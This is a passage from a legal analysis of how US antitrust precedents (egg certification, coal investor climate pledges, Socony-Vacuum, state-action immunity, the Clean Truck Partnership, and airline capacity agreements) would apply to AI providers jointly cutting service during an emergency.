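The ban on backfilling can also be read as either a welfare measure or a limit on output. A new hen can bring disease into a cage and set off fights over rank, so the ban may save hens' lives. It also leaves cages partly empty until the producer replaces the whole flock. If 1% of the hens died each month, for example, the henhouse would hold about 11% fewer hens after a year.

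The all-or-nothing rule makes the label easier to trust, because shoppers do not have to wonder which of a producer's flocks their eggs came from. But it extends the cage limits to eggs whose buyers never asked for those limits. A producer with one supermarket customer that insisted on the label would have to thin every flock, including those that supplied a cake factory.

The program did not limit how many hens or henhouses a producer could own, or how many eggs it could sell. The backfilling ban only prevented producers from filling the places of dead hens, so a producer could maintain its output by building another henhouse. Building one takes time and money, so the rules could still have reduced supply for a while.

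Buyers who sued the producers called the welfare rationale a pretext, according to Justia's summary of a related appeal, *In Re Processed Egg Products* (2018). People buy almost as many eggs when the price rises, so sellers can profit from even a small cut in supply. The buyers also pointed to two practices with no obvious connection to welfare. UEP had recommended that members slaughter hens early, hatch fewer chicks, and bring forward molting, when hens shed their feathers and stop laying. Members had also exported eggs at below-market prices through a second trade group, United States Egg Marketers (USEM), allegedly to keep them off the American market. Rose Acre replied that UEP had only made recommendations and that the exported eggs were surplus. The appeals judges noted that Rose Acre did not explain why UEP had made the recommendations.

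### Three verdicts on the same program

In June 2018, after a five-week trial, the first jury, in Pennsylvania, found that the certification program, the recommendations and the exports made up a single conspiracy to reduce supply, according to Porter Wright, the law firm that defended Rose Acre. The jury found that Rose Acre had taken part, but that the conspiracy had not restrained supply unreasonably, so Rose Acre won. In December 2019 a second Pennsylvania jury rejected a similar claim by supermarket chains because it found no supply conspiracy, according to United Egg Producers (2021). In 2023 a third jury, in Illinois, found for four food manufacturers.

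| Trial | Buyers | Defendants at trial | Agreement to reduce supply? | Unreasonable restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 2018 | A class of direct egg buyers | Rose Acre and two other producers | Yes | No |
| Pennsylvania, 2019 | Kroger, Safeway and other retailers | Rose Acre, UEP and USEM | No | Not reached |
| Illinois, 2023 | Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestlé | Rose Acre, Cal-Maine, UEP and USEM | Yes | Yes |

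The buyers in the first case appealed, arguing that an agreement to reduce supply is illegal per se and that the jury should never have considered whether it was reasonable. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in 2020. It held that the certification program was not an express agreement to reduce supply, because producers could add hens and henhouses. It also saw a plausible benefit to competition in the evidence that less crowded hens live longer and lay more eggs. The egg supply had risen during the alleged conspiracy. The buyers said it would have risen faster without the program, but the judges thought this effect too uncertain to justify applying the per se rule.

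The buyers had quoted a Supreme Court statement that a cartel is illegal per se if it reduces output "in order to increase price". The Third Circuit replied that they had skipped the words "in order to". The per se rule applies when the aim of joint action is to set higher prices, and the buyers had not proved that aim.

Carstensen (2023), in *The Third Circuit's Scrambling of Precedent in Processed Eggs*, criticized the decision. The criticism has some force, because the jury had expressly found a conspiracy to reduce supply, and the Supreme Court's television case, *NCAA*, requires a competitive justification for a naked output limit. But the Third Circuit did not decide whether a bare instruction to produce less, the part of the scheme most like a throttle, would be illegal per se. The buyers had never asked the trial judge which test applied to the slaughter recommendations or the exports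 taken separately.

In Illinois, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2023), the trial judge applied the rule of reason to all the alleged restraints, but the producers still lost. The jury found that the conspiracy had injured the food companies from October 2004 to December 2008 but not from 2009 to 2012, according to Just Food. The companies asked for $25.4 million and were awarded about $17.7 million, most of it to Kraft, as Food Processing reported in *Jury Awards $17.8 Million to Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestle*. Trebling raised the award to more than $53 million.

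Two of the suppliers said they would appeal, according to Vollmert's *Jury orders egg suppliers to pay $17.7 million in damages*. Law360 reported that the trial judge let the verdict stand on September 30, 2024, saying the jury had heard enough to support it. An appeal would go to the Seventh Circuit, which does not have to follow the Third Circuit.

Juries do not give reasons, so any account of why the results differed is partly a guess. The rule of reason governed all three trials, so the legal test does not explain the difference. The period does not explain it either, because the injury found in Illinois falls almost exactly within the dates covered by the first Pennsylvania case. The defendants also overlapped. Rose Acre was a defendant each time, and the two trade groups won in 2019 and lost in 2023.

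How the buyers framed their case may have mattered more. In the first trial they chose to allege one overarching conspiracy, so the jury had to judge the hen rules, the early slaughter and the exports together. The Illinois jury also found one conspiracy, but with four components, including early slaughter and exports, according to Jenner & Block, the food companies' lawyers. The economic evidence probably mattered too. The Pennsylvania trial judge had warned that buyers would need statistical proof that supply would otherwise have grown faster. The Illinois jury evidently accepted some such comparison, because it awarded an overcharge for some years but not others.

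The record is discouraging for a company deciding whether to join an agreed capacity cut, even though the defendants won twice. Rose Acre's favorable verdict against one group of buyers did not protect it from the next group, and the damages verdict came almost 15 years after the overcharges ended.

### Climate pledges and coal output

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest asset managers. Two more states joined later. Together, the three firms held about 25% to 34% of the shares in each of seven publicly traded coal companies, and less in two others. The states allege that the firms agreed to use those shares to make the companies mine less coal. As evidence, they first cite two climate campaigns. All three firms joined the Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative, whose members aimed for net zero emissions across all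 their investments by 2050. BlackRock and State Street also joined Climate Action 100+, which presses large emitters to cut their emissions. The states argue that a coal company can cut its emissions only by selling less coal.

According to the states, the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose by 25.5% from 2019 to 2022, while the companies in which the three firms had invested cut their output of it by 19.2%. In one large western coalfield, those companies cut output by 18.2% while privately owned mines raised theirs by 6.1%. This comparison is the states' best evidence, because all the mines faced the same market. The firms reply that output should be measured from 2020, because the pandemic had already reduced demand, and that it rose from that year. S&P Global's *Complex market factors glossed over in 11-state suit against coal investors* (2025) also attributed the limits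 on production to broader economic and logistical forces.

On August 1, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let the federal antitrust claims proceed (*Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss*, 2025). The judge called the existence of an agreement "a close call". There was no direct evidence of one, because a firm that signs a climate pledge commits itself to the public and not necessarily to the other signatories. But the firms had joined the campaigns at similar times, made similar statements, and then voted against coal company directors or met with management. The judge also saw a motive to act together, because each firm's pressure was more likely to work if the others applied it too.

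The judge listed the firms' apparent moral conviction about climate change among the facts suggesting a conspiracy. He then held that good intentions were no excuse, in line with *Professional Engineers*. If other judges follow him, plaintiffs could use AI executives' sincere belief that their models are dangerous as evidence of a motive to collude, and that belief would not help the executives justify the result. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could argue motive from the defendants' public posts. But the ruling also helps those defendants, because it treats a public pledge as less than a promise to one's rivals.

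The judge declined to apply the per se rule because courts had no experience with investors in one industry agreeing to reduce output in another, but wrote that an agreement among competitors to reduce output within their own industry is unlawful per se. AI providers would be cutting their own output, so they could not use the judge's reason for declining to apply the rule.

The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice had taken the states' side in May 2025. In their *Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025), they argued that cutting carbon was no more a defense here than it would be for airlines that fixed prices by reducing flights. They added that accepting an offer to join a common plan can be evidence of an agreement, and that a restraint can hold output below the competitive level even while total output is rising. Politics clearly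 played a part. The FTC's announcement quoted its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, accusing the firms of "climate change scaremongering". But officials who took AI risk more seriously would still have to deal with the legal argument, as would any company relying on their sympathy.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Vanguard and state attorneys general's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) bars the company for five years from belonging to any organization that advocates specific output or emissions targets. Vanguard must also hand over documents from 2020 to 2024, including its communications with the climate campaigns, and make up to three current or former employees available for questioning. In 2025 the states had no direct evidence of an agreement, and these terms give them a chance to find some. A provider that joined an AI throttle would run the same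 risk, because another member could settle first and turn over everyone's messages.

BlackRock and State Street are still defending the case. In March 2026 they asked the judge to rule for them on part of it, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. They were still pressing that request in May, arguing that too many other markets and companies stand between their investments and household electricity prices, according to Law360's page on the case, *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. AI providers would find that argument harder to make, because many of the customers affected by a throttle buy directly from them.

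### What a court would look for in an AI throttle

A plaintiff's lawyer would first look for what the companies had written about price. The egg buyers in Pennsylvania failed to keep their case under the per se rule partly because they had not proved that the producers meant to raise prices. An email in which one provider's sales chief told another's that a throttle would let both stop offering discounts would supply that proof. An internal estimate of how much revenue a throttle would cost is much less damaging, since any sensible company would make one before cutting service. The providers would want records showing how engineers calculated the megawatts the grid needed and why they chose 30%. Such records could not excuse an express output limit under *Professional Engineers*, but they would make it harder to portray the emergency as a pretext.

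The court would then compare each rule with the danger it was supposed to address. When a grid is failing, the danger comes from electricity use, and a limit on the power each data center draws from that grid addresses it directly. A limit on the number of requests served would also restrain a provider that had switched to its own generators or moved its work to data centers on another, healthy grid, although neither would add to the strain. The egg program left producers free to add henhouses elsewhere, and the Third Circuit relied on that freedom. Providers cannot build a data center in two days, so the nearest equivalent would be permission to shift work to existing machines.

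Some rules would be very hard to explain as a response to an emergency. A promise not to sign up one another's customers during the throttle saves no electricity, and it resembles an agreement to divide the market, which is illegal per se. A throttle that continued after the grid operator had withdrawn its warning would also look like supply control.

The rule that best fits the danger is harder to identify for a cyberattack. If attackers are running AI agents that break into hospital networks, providers could suspend only the agents that can reach outside computers, which would not affect students writing essays. But attackers can disguise their requests as ordinary work, and a narrow rule might miss them. A broader cut would be easier to defend if security staff had recorded at the time why the narrow one would fail. The providers would be in a stronger position still if they agreed on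 how to screen requests and service slowed only as a consequence, because a screening standard, like the cage rules, governs how a company produces rather than how much.

The conduct that triggers a penalty is further evidence of an agreement's purpose. An egg producer that broke the rules lost the right to use a label but could go on selling eggs. The coal companies' directors risked losing the votes of their largest shareholders, allegedly for not doing enough about emissions. In an AI throttle, a provider might use more efficient chips to stay below the agreed electricity limit and still serve all its customers. If the other providers punished it anyway, they would have trouble persuading a judge that they cared only about the grid. Punishing a provider that exceeded the power limit would fit their stated purpose much better.

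Both sides would also need to agree on what normal output was, or persuade a jury. In the coal case, the answer depends on the starting year. An attack could similarly distort the figures for AI service. If attackers' requests had pushed the total 50% above its usual level, a 30% cut would still leave the providers serving 5% more than on a normal day. The providers could fairly say that total output had not fallen below normal, but a legitimate customer whose requests had failed would want to know how much of that output had gone to the attackers.

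## When officials ask for restraint: oil companies and truck makers

The egg producers and the coal investors acted for public purposes they had chosen themselves. In an emergency, AI providers would more likely be responding to an official's request. For example, an energy secretary might call four chief executives and ask each to cut capacity by 30% by evening. Under a 1940 Supreme Court decision, that request would not protect the companies if customers sued, unless a statute gave the official's approval that effect.

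### The letter to the oil companies

In the early 1930s American oil fields produced far more oil than the market could absorb. Small refiners with little storage had to sell their gasoline for whatever they could get, and this "distress gasoline" lowered prices for everyone. In 1933 Congress responded to the wider economic slump with the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let each industry draw up a code of fair competition. Once the President approved a code, conduct that complied with it was exempt from the antitrust laws.

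The Secretary of the Interior administered the oil code. In July 1934 he wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice-president of the oil company Socony-Vacuum who chaired an industry committee, "requesting and authorizing" him to set up local committees to end price wars and stabilize prices. The defendants later offered to prove that Arnott's lawyer had called the letter "not precisely an approval" but "for all practical purposes a complete protection". A lawyer for an AI company might be tempted to give similar advice after the energy secretary's call.

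Early in 1935 Arnott's group estimated that about 17 independent refiners would produce 600 to 700 tank cars of distress gasoline a month. Each large company chose one or more of these refiners as "dancing partners" and agreed, without a formal contract, to buy their surplus. Between March 4 and June 3, the low quotation for one grade of gasoline in Oklahoma rose 29%, from 4.375 to 5.625 cents a gallon.

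Federal officials knew about the buying, and there was no evidence that they told Arnott to stop. But in April 1935 the Secretary reminded him that agreements that might conflict with the antitrust laws needed specific approval, which the companies never obtained. The government prosecuted them, a jury convicted them, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940).

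The companies admitted that they lacked the approval that would have made them immune, but they wanted to use the officials' attitude as evidence that the buying had been reasonable. The Court held that the trial judge had rightly excluded such evidence, because price fixing is illegal per se, whether or not it is reasonable. It added that officials who had "winked at" the programs or "tacitly approved them" could not have conferred immunity anyway. Congress had set one procedure for obtaining it, and if informal approval also worked, "virtual volunteers" would be setting national policy. Even a proper approval would have lapsed in June 1935 along with the Act that authorized it, and the companies had kept buying well into 1936.

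AI providers could point out that, unlike the oil companies, they did not mean to raise prices. If that kept the per se rule from applying, the official's request would become useful evidence of why they acted. But the request would still not make them immune, because the Court's reasoning about who can grant immunity does not depend on what the companies hoped to achieve.

The oil industry also cut production, which resembles a throttle more than the buying does. In March 1935 the code authorities, with the Secretary's approval, asked the large companies to make 1.4 million fewer barrels of gasoline that month, and the companies cut about 960,000. The Court mentioned this only as background and as another possible cause of the higher prices. The companies probably had a better claim to protection for the cut than for the buying, because the code's own authorities had requested it, but nobody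 had to decide the point.

An official's assurance can help a defendant more in a criminal case than in a civil one. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out a protest leader's conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse because the police had in effect told him he could. In 1973 the Court let a company accused of dumping waste in a river try to show that federal regulations had misled it. An AI executive who had relied on a clear assurance from the Justice Department could make a similar argument against prosecution. The argument would be weaker if the assurance came from an energy secretary, who does not enforce antitrust law, and it would not defeat a customer's claim for treble damages.

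### What a state can authorize

State governments can do more than federal officials acting without a statute, because the Supreme Court reads the Sherman Act as a restriction on private businesses, not on the states. In the leading case, *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a California program for the 1940 raisin crop let growers sell only 30% of their standard raisins through ordinary channels and required them to put the rest into pools controlled by a program committee. The Court assumed that the same scheme would have been illegal if growers had organized it privately. It upheld the program because the state had adopted and enforced it as an act of government, even though growers had proposed it and voted for it.

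The Court also warned that a state cannot shield people from the Sherman Act simply by authorizing them to violate it. It turned that warning into a two-part test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980). The restraint must follow a clearly stated policy of the state, and the state must actively supervise it. California required wine producers and wholesalers to file their prices, and it could fine wholesalers that sold below those prices or take away their licenses. The policy was clear enough, but the scheme failed the second part of the test because the state enforced privately chosen prices without reviewing whether they were reasonable.

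Later cases made the supervision requirement stricter. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers jointly set rates that took effect unless a state objected, and the Court refused immunity where officials had the power to review the rates but hardly used it. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practicing dentists had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that the board needed supervision too, because its members were regulating their own competitors.

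If a governor used a press conference to ask every AI company with a data center in the state to join in a 30% cut for two days, the request alone would probably fail both parts of the test. A governor's general emergency powers may not supply the clear policy, since the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Phoebe Putney* (2013) that a general power to buy hospitals did not show that Georgia meant to let hospital mergers reduce competition. A statute that lets the governor ration electricity comes closer to supplying that policy, because rationing necessarily limits how companies can use electricity. The Court has left open whether a governor's own decision is automatically protected, as a state legislature's is.

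Supervision is easier to arrange than the two-day deadline suggests. The Court said in the dental case that the requirement is flexible and need not mean daily involvement in a company's affairs. An engineer at the state's utility commission could review the proposed cuts, change any that went too far, and end the throttle when the danger passed, but would have to actually exercise that judgment. If the providers submitted a plan at noon and it took effect at one o'clock because nobody had objected, the arrangement would resemble the title insurers' rates.

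A specialist AI regulator would understand the plan better, but it might borrow its specialists from the companies. If engineers on loan from two large providers decided how much capacity a third had to cut, the third could fairly compare them to the dentists, so an independent official would have to make the final decision.

Many of the customers would live in other states, which does not by itself defeat the immunity. The program in *Parker* survived even though California's growers sold most of their raisins elsewhere. But the governor would have trouble claiming authority over data centers outside the state, and if the providers agreed to extend the cut to them, they would need some other protection for that part.

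### Immunity implied from federal regulation

Congress sometimes regulates an industry so closely that courts infer an antitrust exemption that isn't in the statute. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring to make buyers of shares in new companies promise to buy more shares later at higher prices, or to pay unusually high commissions on other business. The Supreme Court held that securities law ruled out the antitrust claims because the two bodies of law were "clearly incompatible" in this setting.

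The Court considered four things: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had authority to supervise the conduct, it was using that authority, applying both antitrust and securities law risked conflicting rules, and the conflict concerned practices central to securities regulation. Banks selling new shares must talk to one another and to investors, and only a fine line separates proper from improper discussions. Juries across the country might draw that line differently from the SEC, which could deter banks from conversations that the SEC allows.

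An AI throttle would fail at the start of that inquiry. No federal agency supervises how much service AI companies provide in the way the SEC supervises share offerings, so antitrust law would not contradict any detailed regulation. Regulation of the electricity supply would not obviously be enough. In *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), the Court refused to infer immunity even for an electric utility whose federal regulator had some power over the disputed conduct.

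If Congress creates an AI regulator, its lawyers could cite *Credit Suisse* to argue for an implied exemption from antitrust law. Much would depend on whether Congress included a clause preserving antitrust law, as it did for telephone companies in 1996. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that the telephone clause prevented an implied exemption. Providers that want immunity for a capacity cut would be wiser to seek an explicit exemption.

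### California's bargain with the truck makers

America's heavy-truck makers agreed to follow the California Air Resources Board's (CARB) rules even if it turned out that CARB had no authority to issue them. Between 2020 and 2023, CARB issued several sets of truck regulations. They required manufacturers to sell a rising share of zero-emission trucks, cut the nitrogen oxides permitted from new engines by three quarters starting in model year 2024, and allowed only zero-emission trucks from model year 2036. California needs a waiver from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can enforce its own vehicle standards.

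The manufacturers objected that they had too little time, and their trade association sued in 2022. CARB opened talks that fall. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025), CARB wanted to avoid more lawsuits and the companies wanted more time. After nine months, CARB and the manufacturers announced the Clean Truck Partnership in July 2023. CARB agreed to align its nitrogen oxide rules with the federal ones from 2027. The manufacturers promised to meet its regulations and not to challenge them, "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over CARB's authority.

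The signatories included Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo, which together sell about 99% of the country's heavy trucks. The FTC investigated whether the deal was an illegal agreement among them. The commissioners objected in the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) that the deal capped sales of certain products and that its emissions limits would in practice also hold down production.

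The FTC doubted that the state's involvement made the agreement immune from antitrust law. All the companies had signed the same contract, so one company might try to enforce it against another that sold too many diesel trucks, and private competitors would then be acting as regulators. The companies had also promised to comply whatever the courts decided, which the FTC's staff called the "Dead Hand Provision". The commissioners argued that this provision left the companies bound to one another even where the state had no authority, and that California's voters had no obvious way to change it.

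The worry about companies suing each other is the least convincing of these objections. The manufacturers told the FTC that none of them had ever tried to do so, and the federal judge in California noted that the agreement contained no penalties. The argument about voters has some force, but a state limits its future choices whenever it signs a long-term contract.

The promise to comply even without legal authority is much harder to defend. A joint promise to obey a valid regulation adds little, because the regulation already binds every manufacturer, but if the regulation is no longer valid, only the agreement binds them. Some of the rules lacked that authority when the companies signed. The EPA had granted a waiver for the rising sales quotas but not for the nitrogen oxide rules, which got theirs in January 2025. CARB withdrew its waiver request for the 2036 rule that same month and never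 got one.

On June 12, 2025, President Trump signed congressional resolutions canceling the waivers. The Justice Department wrote to three of the manufacturers on August 7, telling them to stop complying with both the regulations and the Partnership. On August 11 all four sued CARB. Nebraska had filed an antitrust suit against them the previous November, and they ended it by conceding that the Partnership was "void" (Nebraska Attorney General, 2025).

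The FTC closed its investigation the next day. The manufacturers had promised to decide independently which trucks to sell. They had also promised never again to sign a deal with a state if the deal fixed output or emissions and let competitors enforce it, or if it contained a dead-hand clause. The FTC added that closing the case was "not to be construed as a determination that a violation did not occur".

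No court tested the FTC's theory, and the commissioners plainly disliked the policy as well as the contract. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that environmental and social goals "can never justify unlawful collusion", and presented the outcome as part of the President's campaign for fossil fuels. Commissioners who favored electric trucks might have seen the same contract as ordinary regulation, but they would still have had to explain why antitrust law did not apply to the promises that CARB had no power to enforce.

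On October 27, 2025, CARB sued the truck makers for breach of contract and sought a court order making them comply. Four days later, the federal judge barred CARB from enforcing the Partnership while the truck makers' suit continued. She found serious doubt about whether federal clean air law allowed the agreement, and did not rule on antitrust. The two sides were still filing competing requests for judgment in June 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board*.

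AI providers could avoid the worst of these problems if each gave the governor a separate written commitment that no other provider could enforce, and that ended when the emergency order expired or a court suspended it. Separate commitments would not help much if the companies had first agreed on the percentage cuts among themselves.

### The carmakers' earlier deal

California had made a similar bargain with carmakers four years earlier. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW announced a framework to cut greenhouse gas emissions from new cars by about 3.7% a year. The first Trump administration was then preparing to relax the federal standards. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry the next month and closed it in February 2020 without bringing a case or publishing its reasons.

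John Elias, a career lawyer in the department's antitrust division, told a House committee that June that political appointees had ordered the inquiry the day after the President attacked the deal on Twitter. His account makes the inquiry poor evidence that the deal was illegal. The decision to close it is not much better evidence that the deal was legal, because prosecutors drop cases for many reasons.

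The two deals differed in three ways. The four carmakers had roughly 30% of the American market, so buyers could go to Toyota or General Motors instead, whereas truck buyers had almost no other manufacturers to choose from. A promise to make cleaner cars also restricts output less directly than a cap on sales. Later in 2020 the carmakers signed individual agreements with California, so the FTC's eventual objection to the truck makers' single contract would not apply to them. A throttle that covered every large AI provider and set a percentage cut would resemble the truck deal more than the car deal, both in market share and in how directly it restricted output.

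### Requests, brokered agreements and orders

An official's request for restraint does not necessarily create an agreement between the companies, since each may decide for itself to help. But the energy secretary could become a go-between, like the cinema operator in *Interstate Circuit*. A provider that told the secretary it would cut capacity if its competitors did could hardly claim afterwards to have decided alone.

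When an official asks for restraint but does not require it, the companies bear almost all of the legal risk. A company that refuses may lose the government's goodwill but has no antitrust problem, while one that cooperates too closely with its rivals may owe treble damages.

The risk grows when the official brokers an agreement, for example by hosting a meeting where the providers settle who cuts how much. A plaintiff can then use the minutes to prove the agreement instead of having to infer it. The official's presence does not give the providers immunity. Immunity would require a state program that passes the *Midcal* test or a federal statute such as the Defense Production Act, which protects approved voluntary agreements. The providers also risk another government objecting, as happened when one government told the truck makers to stop complying and another sued them for not complying.

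Companies face much less antitrust risk when the government orders them to act. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a city's rent ceilings were illegal price-fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed because the city had imposed the ceilings by itself, and landlords who obey the law have not conspired with one another. Four AI providers that each received a binding order to cut service by 30% would be in the same position. Customers would still lose service, but their main dispute would be with the government, which would have to show that it had the power to give the order.

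An order protects only the conduct it requires. During the Second World War, Canada's government made a subsidiary of Union Carbide the country's sole purchasing agent for vanadium, a metal used in steel. A rival supplier, Continental Ore, said the subsidiary had used that position to shut it out of the market. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), the Supreme Court let the claim proceed because nothing suggested that Canadian officials had ordered or approved the exclusion. An order to cut service by 30% would likewise not protect providers that also agreed not to pursue one another's customers. If the order required the providers to divide the cut among themselves, their bargaining over shares could raise the same problem of private regulation as in *Midcal*.

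Officials may prefer to hint at what will happen to companies that don't cooperate. A hint is much less useful to a company than an order, because a business that joins an illegal agreement under pressure generally can't defend itself by saying it was reluctant. Even a provider that is willing to cut service should therefore ask the official for a written order, if any law lets the official issue one. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects that request, even when all the providers make it together.

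## Airline capacity cuts agreed under government supervision

Aviation offers the closest precedents for competitors that cut capacity together without breaking antitrust law. Since 1971, federal agencies have approved some such agreements between US airlines and imposed other cuts themselves. The economics resemble those of AI services because neither airlines nor AI providers can store unused capacity, such as an empty seat on a departing flight or an idle hour on a chip, to sell later.

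### American, TWA and United

In 1970 TWA lost $65 million, United $40 million and American $26 million, largely because they flew too many empty seats. Traffic had declined just as the airlines were bringing larger planes into service. On four major routes they cut flights by 13% between 1970 and 1971 but still offered 13% more seats, and passengers filled only 32% of the seats. Each airline feared that if it cut further, the other two would take its passengers.

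Under the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airline routes and fares, could approve agreements between airlines, and its approval carried antitrust immunity. In August 1970 the three airlines agreed to reduce seats across 15 routes for two years. The Board refused to approve the agreement because two years was too long and the airlines had to meet only a combined total for all the routes. They could have kept competing hard between New York and Los Angeles while cutting quieter routes such as Memphis to Los Angeles.

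The Board let the airlines negotiate again, and in August 1971 it approved a one-year agreement that set the number of flights on each of four routes. Outside the summer, weekly round trips between New York and Los Angeles fell from 185 to 132, and between New York and San Francisco from 143 to 89. The airlines hoped to fill 50% to 60% of their seats. They had to promise not to move the spare planes to other routes or to charter flights, where they would have taken business from airlines outside the agreement.

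The pilots' union challenged the approval. In 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Board did not have to hold a full hearing on competition, partly because the agreement covered so few routes for so short a time. But the court told the Board to explain how it had weighed the harm to airline employees.

The Board's objection to a combined total also applies to AI. A provider that had to cut its total service by 30% could keep serving the business customers its rivals were trying to win, and make the entire cut in service to customers who couldn't easily leave, such as hospitals. A regulator could prevent this by setting limits for each type of customer, but it would then have to decide whose work matters most.

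The same airlines made further agreements during the fuel shortage of 1973. The Board approved them quickly, as Judge Wilkey (1975) described in *United States of America, Petitioner, v. Civil Aeronautics Board*. On October 12, the government announced that it would ration jet fuel from November 1. Each airline would get at most what it had used in 1972, roughly 90% to 93% of what it would otherwise have burned. The Board let airlines start discussing their schedules the day of the announcement. American, TWA and United submitted agreements covering 20 routes on October 23, and the Board approved them on October 31.

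The Board argued that small cities would suffer if airlines made cuts separately. Each airline would protect its flights on the most competitive routes, and two airlines might abandon the same quiet route at once, each expecting the other to keep serving it. They would also crowd their remaining flights into the most popular hours. The Justice Department replied that airlines had every reason to keep routes where they faced no competition, and that flights cluster at popular hours because people want to fly then. If a city did lose too many flights, the Board could order a minimum level of service. Neither side had much evidence, and the Board never asked the airlines what they would cut without an agreement.

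An official considering an AI throttle could spend an afternoon asking each provider, in confidence, how it would cut service by 30% on its own. An agreement would add little if every plan kept hospitals and emergency services running, but the official would have a reason to coordinate the plans if they all dropped the same free services for schools.

The fuel agreements expired in April 1974, and that July the Board voted three to two to approve nearly identical ones, although the oil embargo had ended. In April 1975 the appeals court upheld the original approval but set aside the renewal. Wilkey wrote that the emergency had excused the Board's guesswork in October 1973, but that this excuse "had expired long before" the following July. The Board had not tested its assumptions in the intervening months. An administrative law judge had already found, in November 1974, that the airlines' other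 agreements, made because of financial distress, were against the public interest.

The court did not go as far as the Justice Department, which argued that the Board should approve an agreement only if nothing less harmful to competition could achieve the same end. The judges found no such rule in the 1958 Act, which listed competition as one of several factors for the Board to weigh. The Board's own test required a "clear showing" that an anticompetitive agreement met a serious transportation need or secured important public benefits.

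The fuel agreements were also easier to justify than the 1971 agreement because rationing had already limited how much the airlines could fly, so the agreements mostly settled where to cut. AI providers would be in a similar position if a grid operator capped the electricity their data centers could use and they agreed how to share it. If they chose the 30% themselves, they would be more like the airlines of 1971. Either way, they would not have the immunity that the Board could give airlines, unless Congress passed a comparable statute.

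Such a statute should also settle whether anyone can bring an antitrust case over conduct that an agency approved if a court later overturns the approval, which the court expressly left open. Otherwise, a provider that throttled for two days with a regulator's approval could not be sure it was safe from a claim for treble damages.

### Hawaii's two airlines

Congress began to deregulate the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the Board. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress briefly revived antitrust immunity for airlines flying within a single state. Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii had the provision inserted as Section 116 of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act. The state's governor first had to declare that an agreement was necessary to keep air service available. The Department of Transportation then had to find that the state had extraordinary transportation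 needs and that approval was in the public interest. Immunity could last only until October 1, 2002, or a year longer with an extension.

Only Aloha Airlines and Hawaiian Airlines used the provision. They provided about 95% of the service between Hawaii's five main airports, and traffic had fallen sharply after the attacks. After their merger talks failed in March 2002, they agreed to set a combined monthly total of seats, weighted by distance, and to supply half each. Under the agreement, they could not coordinate fares or the schedules of individual routes, and at least one of them had to keep serving every route.

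Under the agreement, whichever of Hawaiian and Aloha carried more than half of their combined traffic had to pay the other. *Collusive Duopoly* (Blair, Mak and Bonham, 2007) gives an example in which Hawaiian's passengers fly 51 million miles in a month and Aloha's fly 45 million. Hawaiian is 3 million miles above an equal share and owes 10 cents a mile on the excess, or $300,000. If it has also supplied 51.2% of the seats, the rate rises to 30 cents and the payment to $900,000. At that rate, winning one passenger from Aloha on the 216-mile flight from Honolulu to Hilo would cost Hawaiian $64.80, when the cheapest one-way fare was $69. Carrying a passenger who would otherwise have stayed at home would cost half as much. Either way, the airline had little reason to lower its fares to fill an empty seat.

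The Justice Department opposed the agreement. It said both airlines had already cut capacity by more than traffic had fallen, neither was about to leave the islands, and the payments would discourage lower fares. It also read section 116 as protecting the state's air service, which one surviving airline could provide. The airlines replied that they were still losing money and that neither would cut further on its own, for fear of losing its market position.

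On September 30, the Department of Transportation sided with the airlines in its *Order Approving Agreement and Granting Antitrust Immunity* (2002). It read the statute as protecting the services of both companies and concluded that it had no authority to investigate the facts behind the governor's declaration. The governor had based that declaration partly on the airlines' "stated need" for the agreement, so the airlines' account of their own finances helped support the declaration and, through it, the approval.

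An official who approves an AI throttle could repeat this mistake, more easily in some emergencies than in others. A grid operator measures the load on its own network, so it can tell that a blackout is near without relying on AI companies. In a cyberattack that uses several companies' models, however, the best evidence may be in the providers' own logs, and an official who approved a throttle based on those logs would need staff who could interpret them.

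The Department of Transportation shared some of the worry about fares. It required each airline to report its traffic and average fares on every route each month, along with figures for July to September 2002 for comparison. It could revoke the immunity at any time without a hearing. These conditions were sensible, but Blair and colleagues say the department then failed to monitor the agreement. The title insurers in *Ticor* lost their immunity through similar neglect by state officials, but Aloha and Hawaiian did not face the same test of supervision, because their immunity came from a federal statute and an express order.

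### Fares during and after the immunity

The two airlines had assured the department that their agreement would not raise fares. Blair and colleagues checked this against a federal price index based on a 10% sample of tickets. The table shows how much fares changed in the year to the fourth quarter of 2002, 2003 and 2004. The airlines did not meet to coordinate capacity until late October 2002, so the agreement could have had little effect before 2003.

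| Airport | Year to late 2002 | Year to late 2003 | Year to late 2004 | Interisland share of boardings, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | +4.0% | +10.1% | +4.1% | 49% |
| Kahului | +1.5% | +20.9% | +2.0% | 53% |
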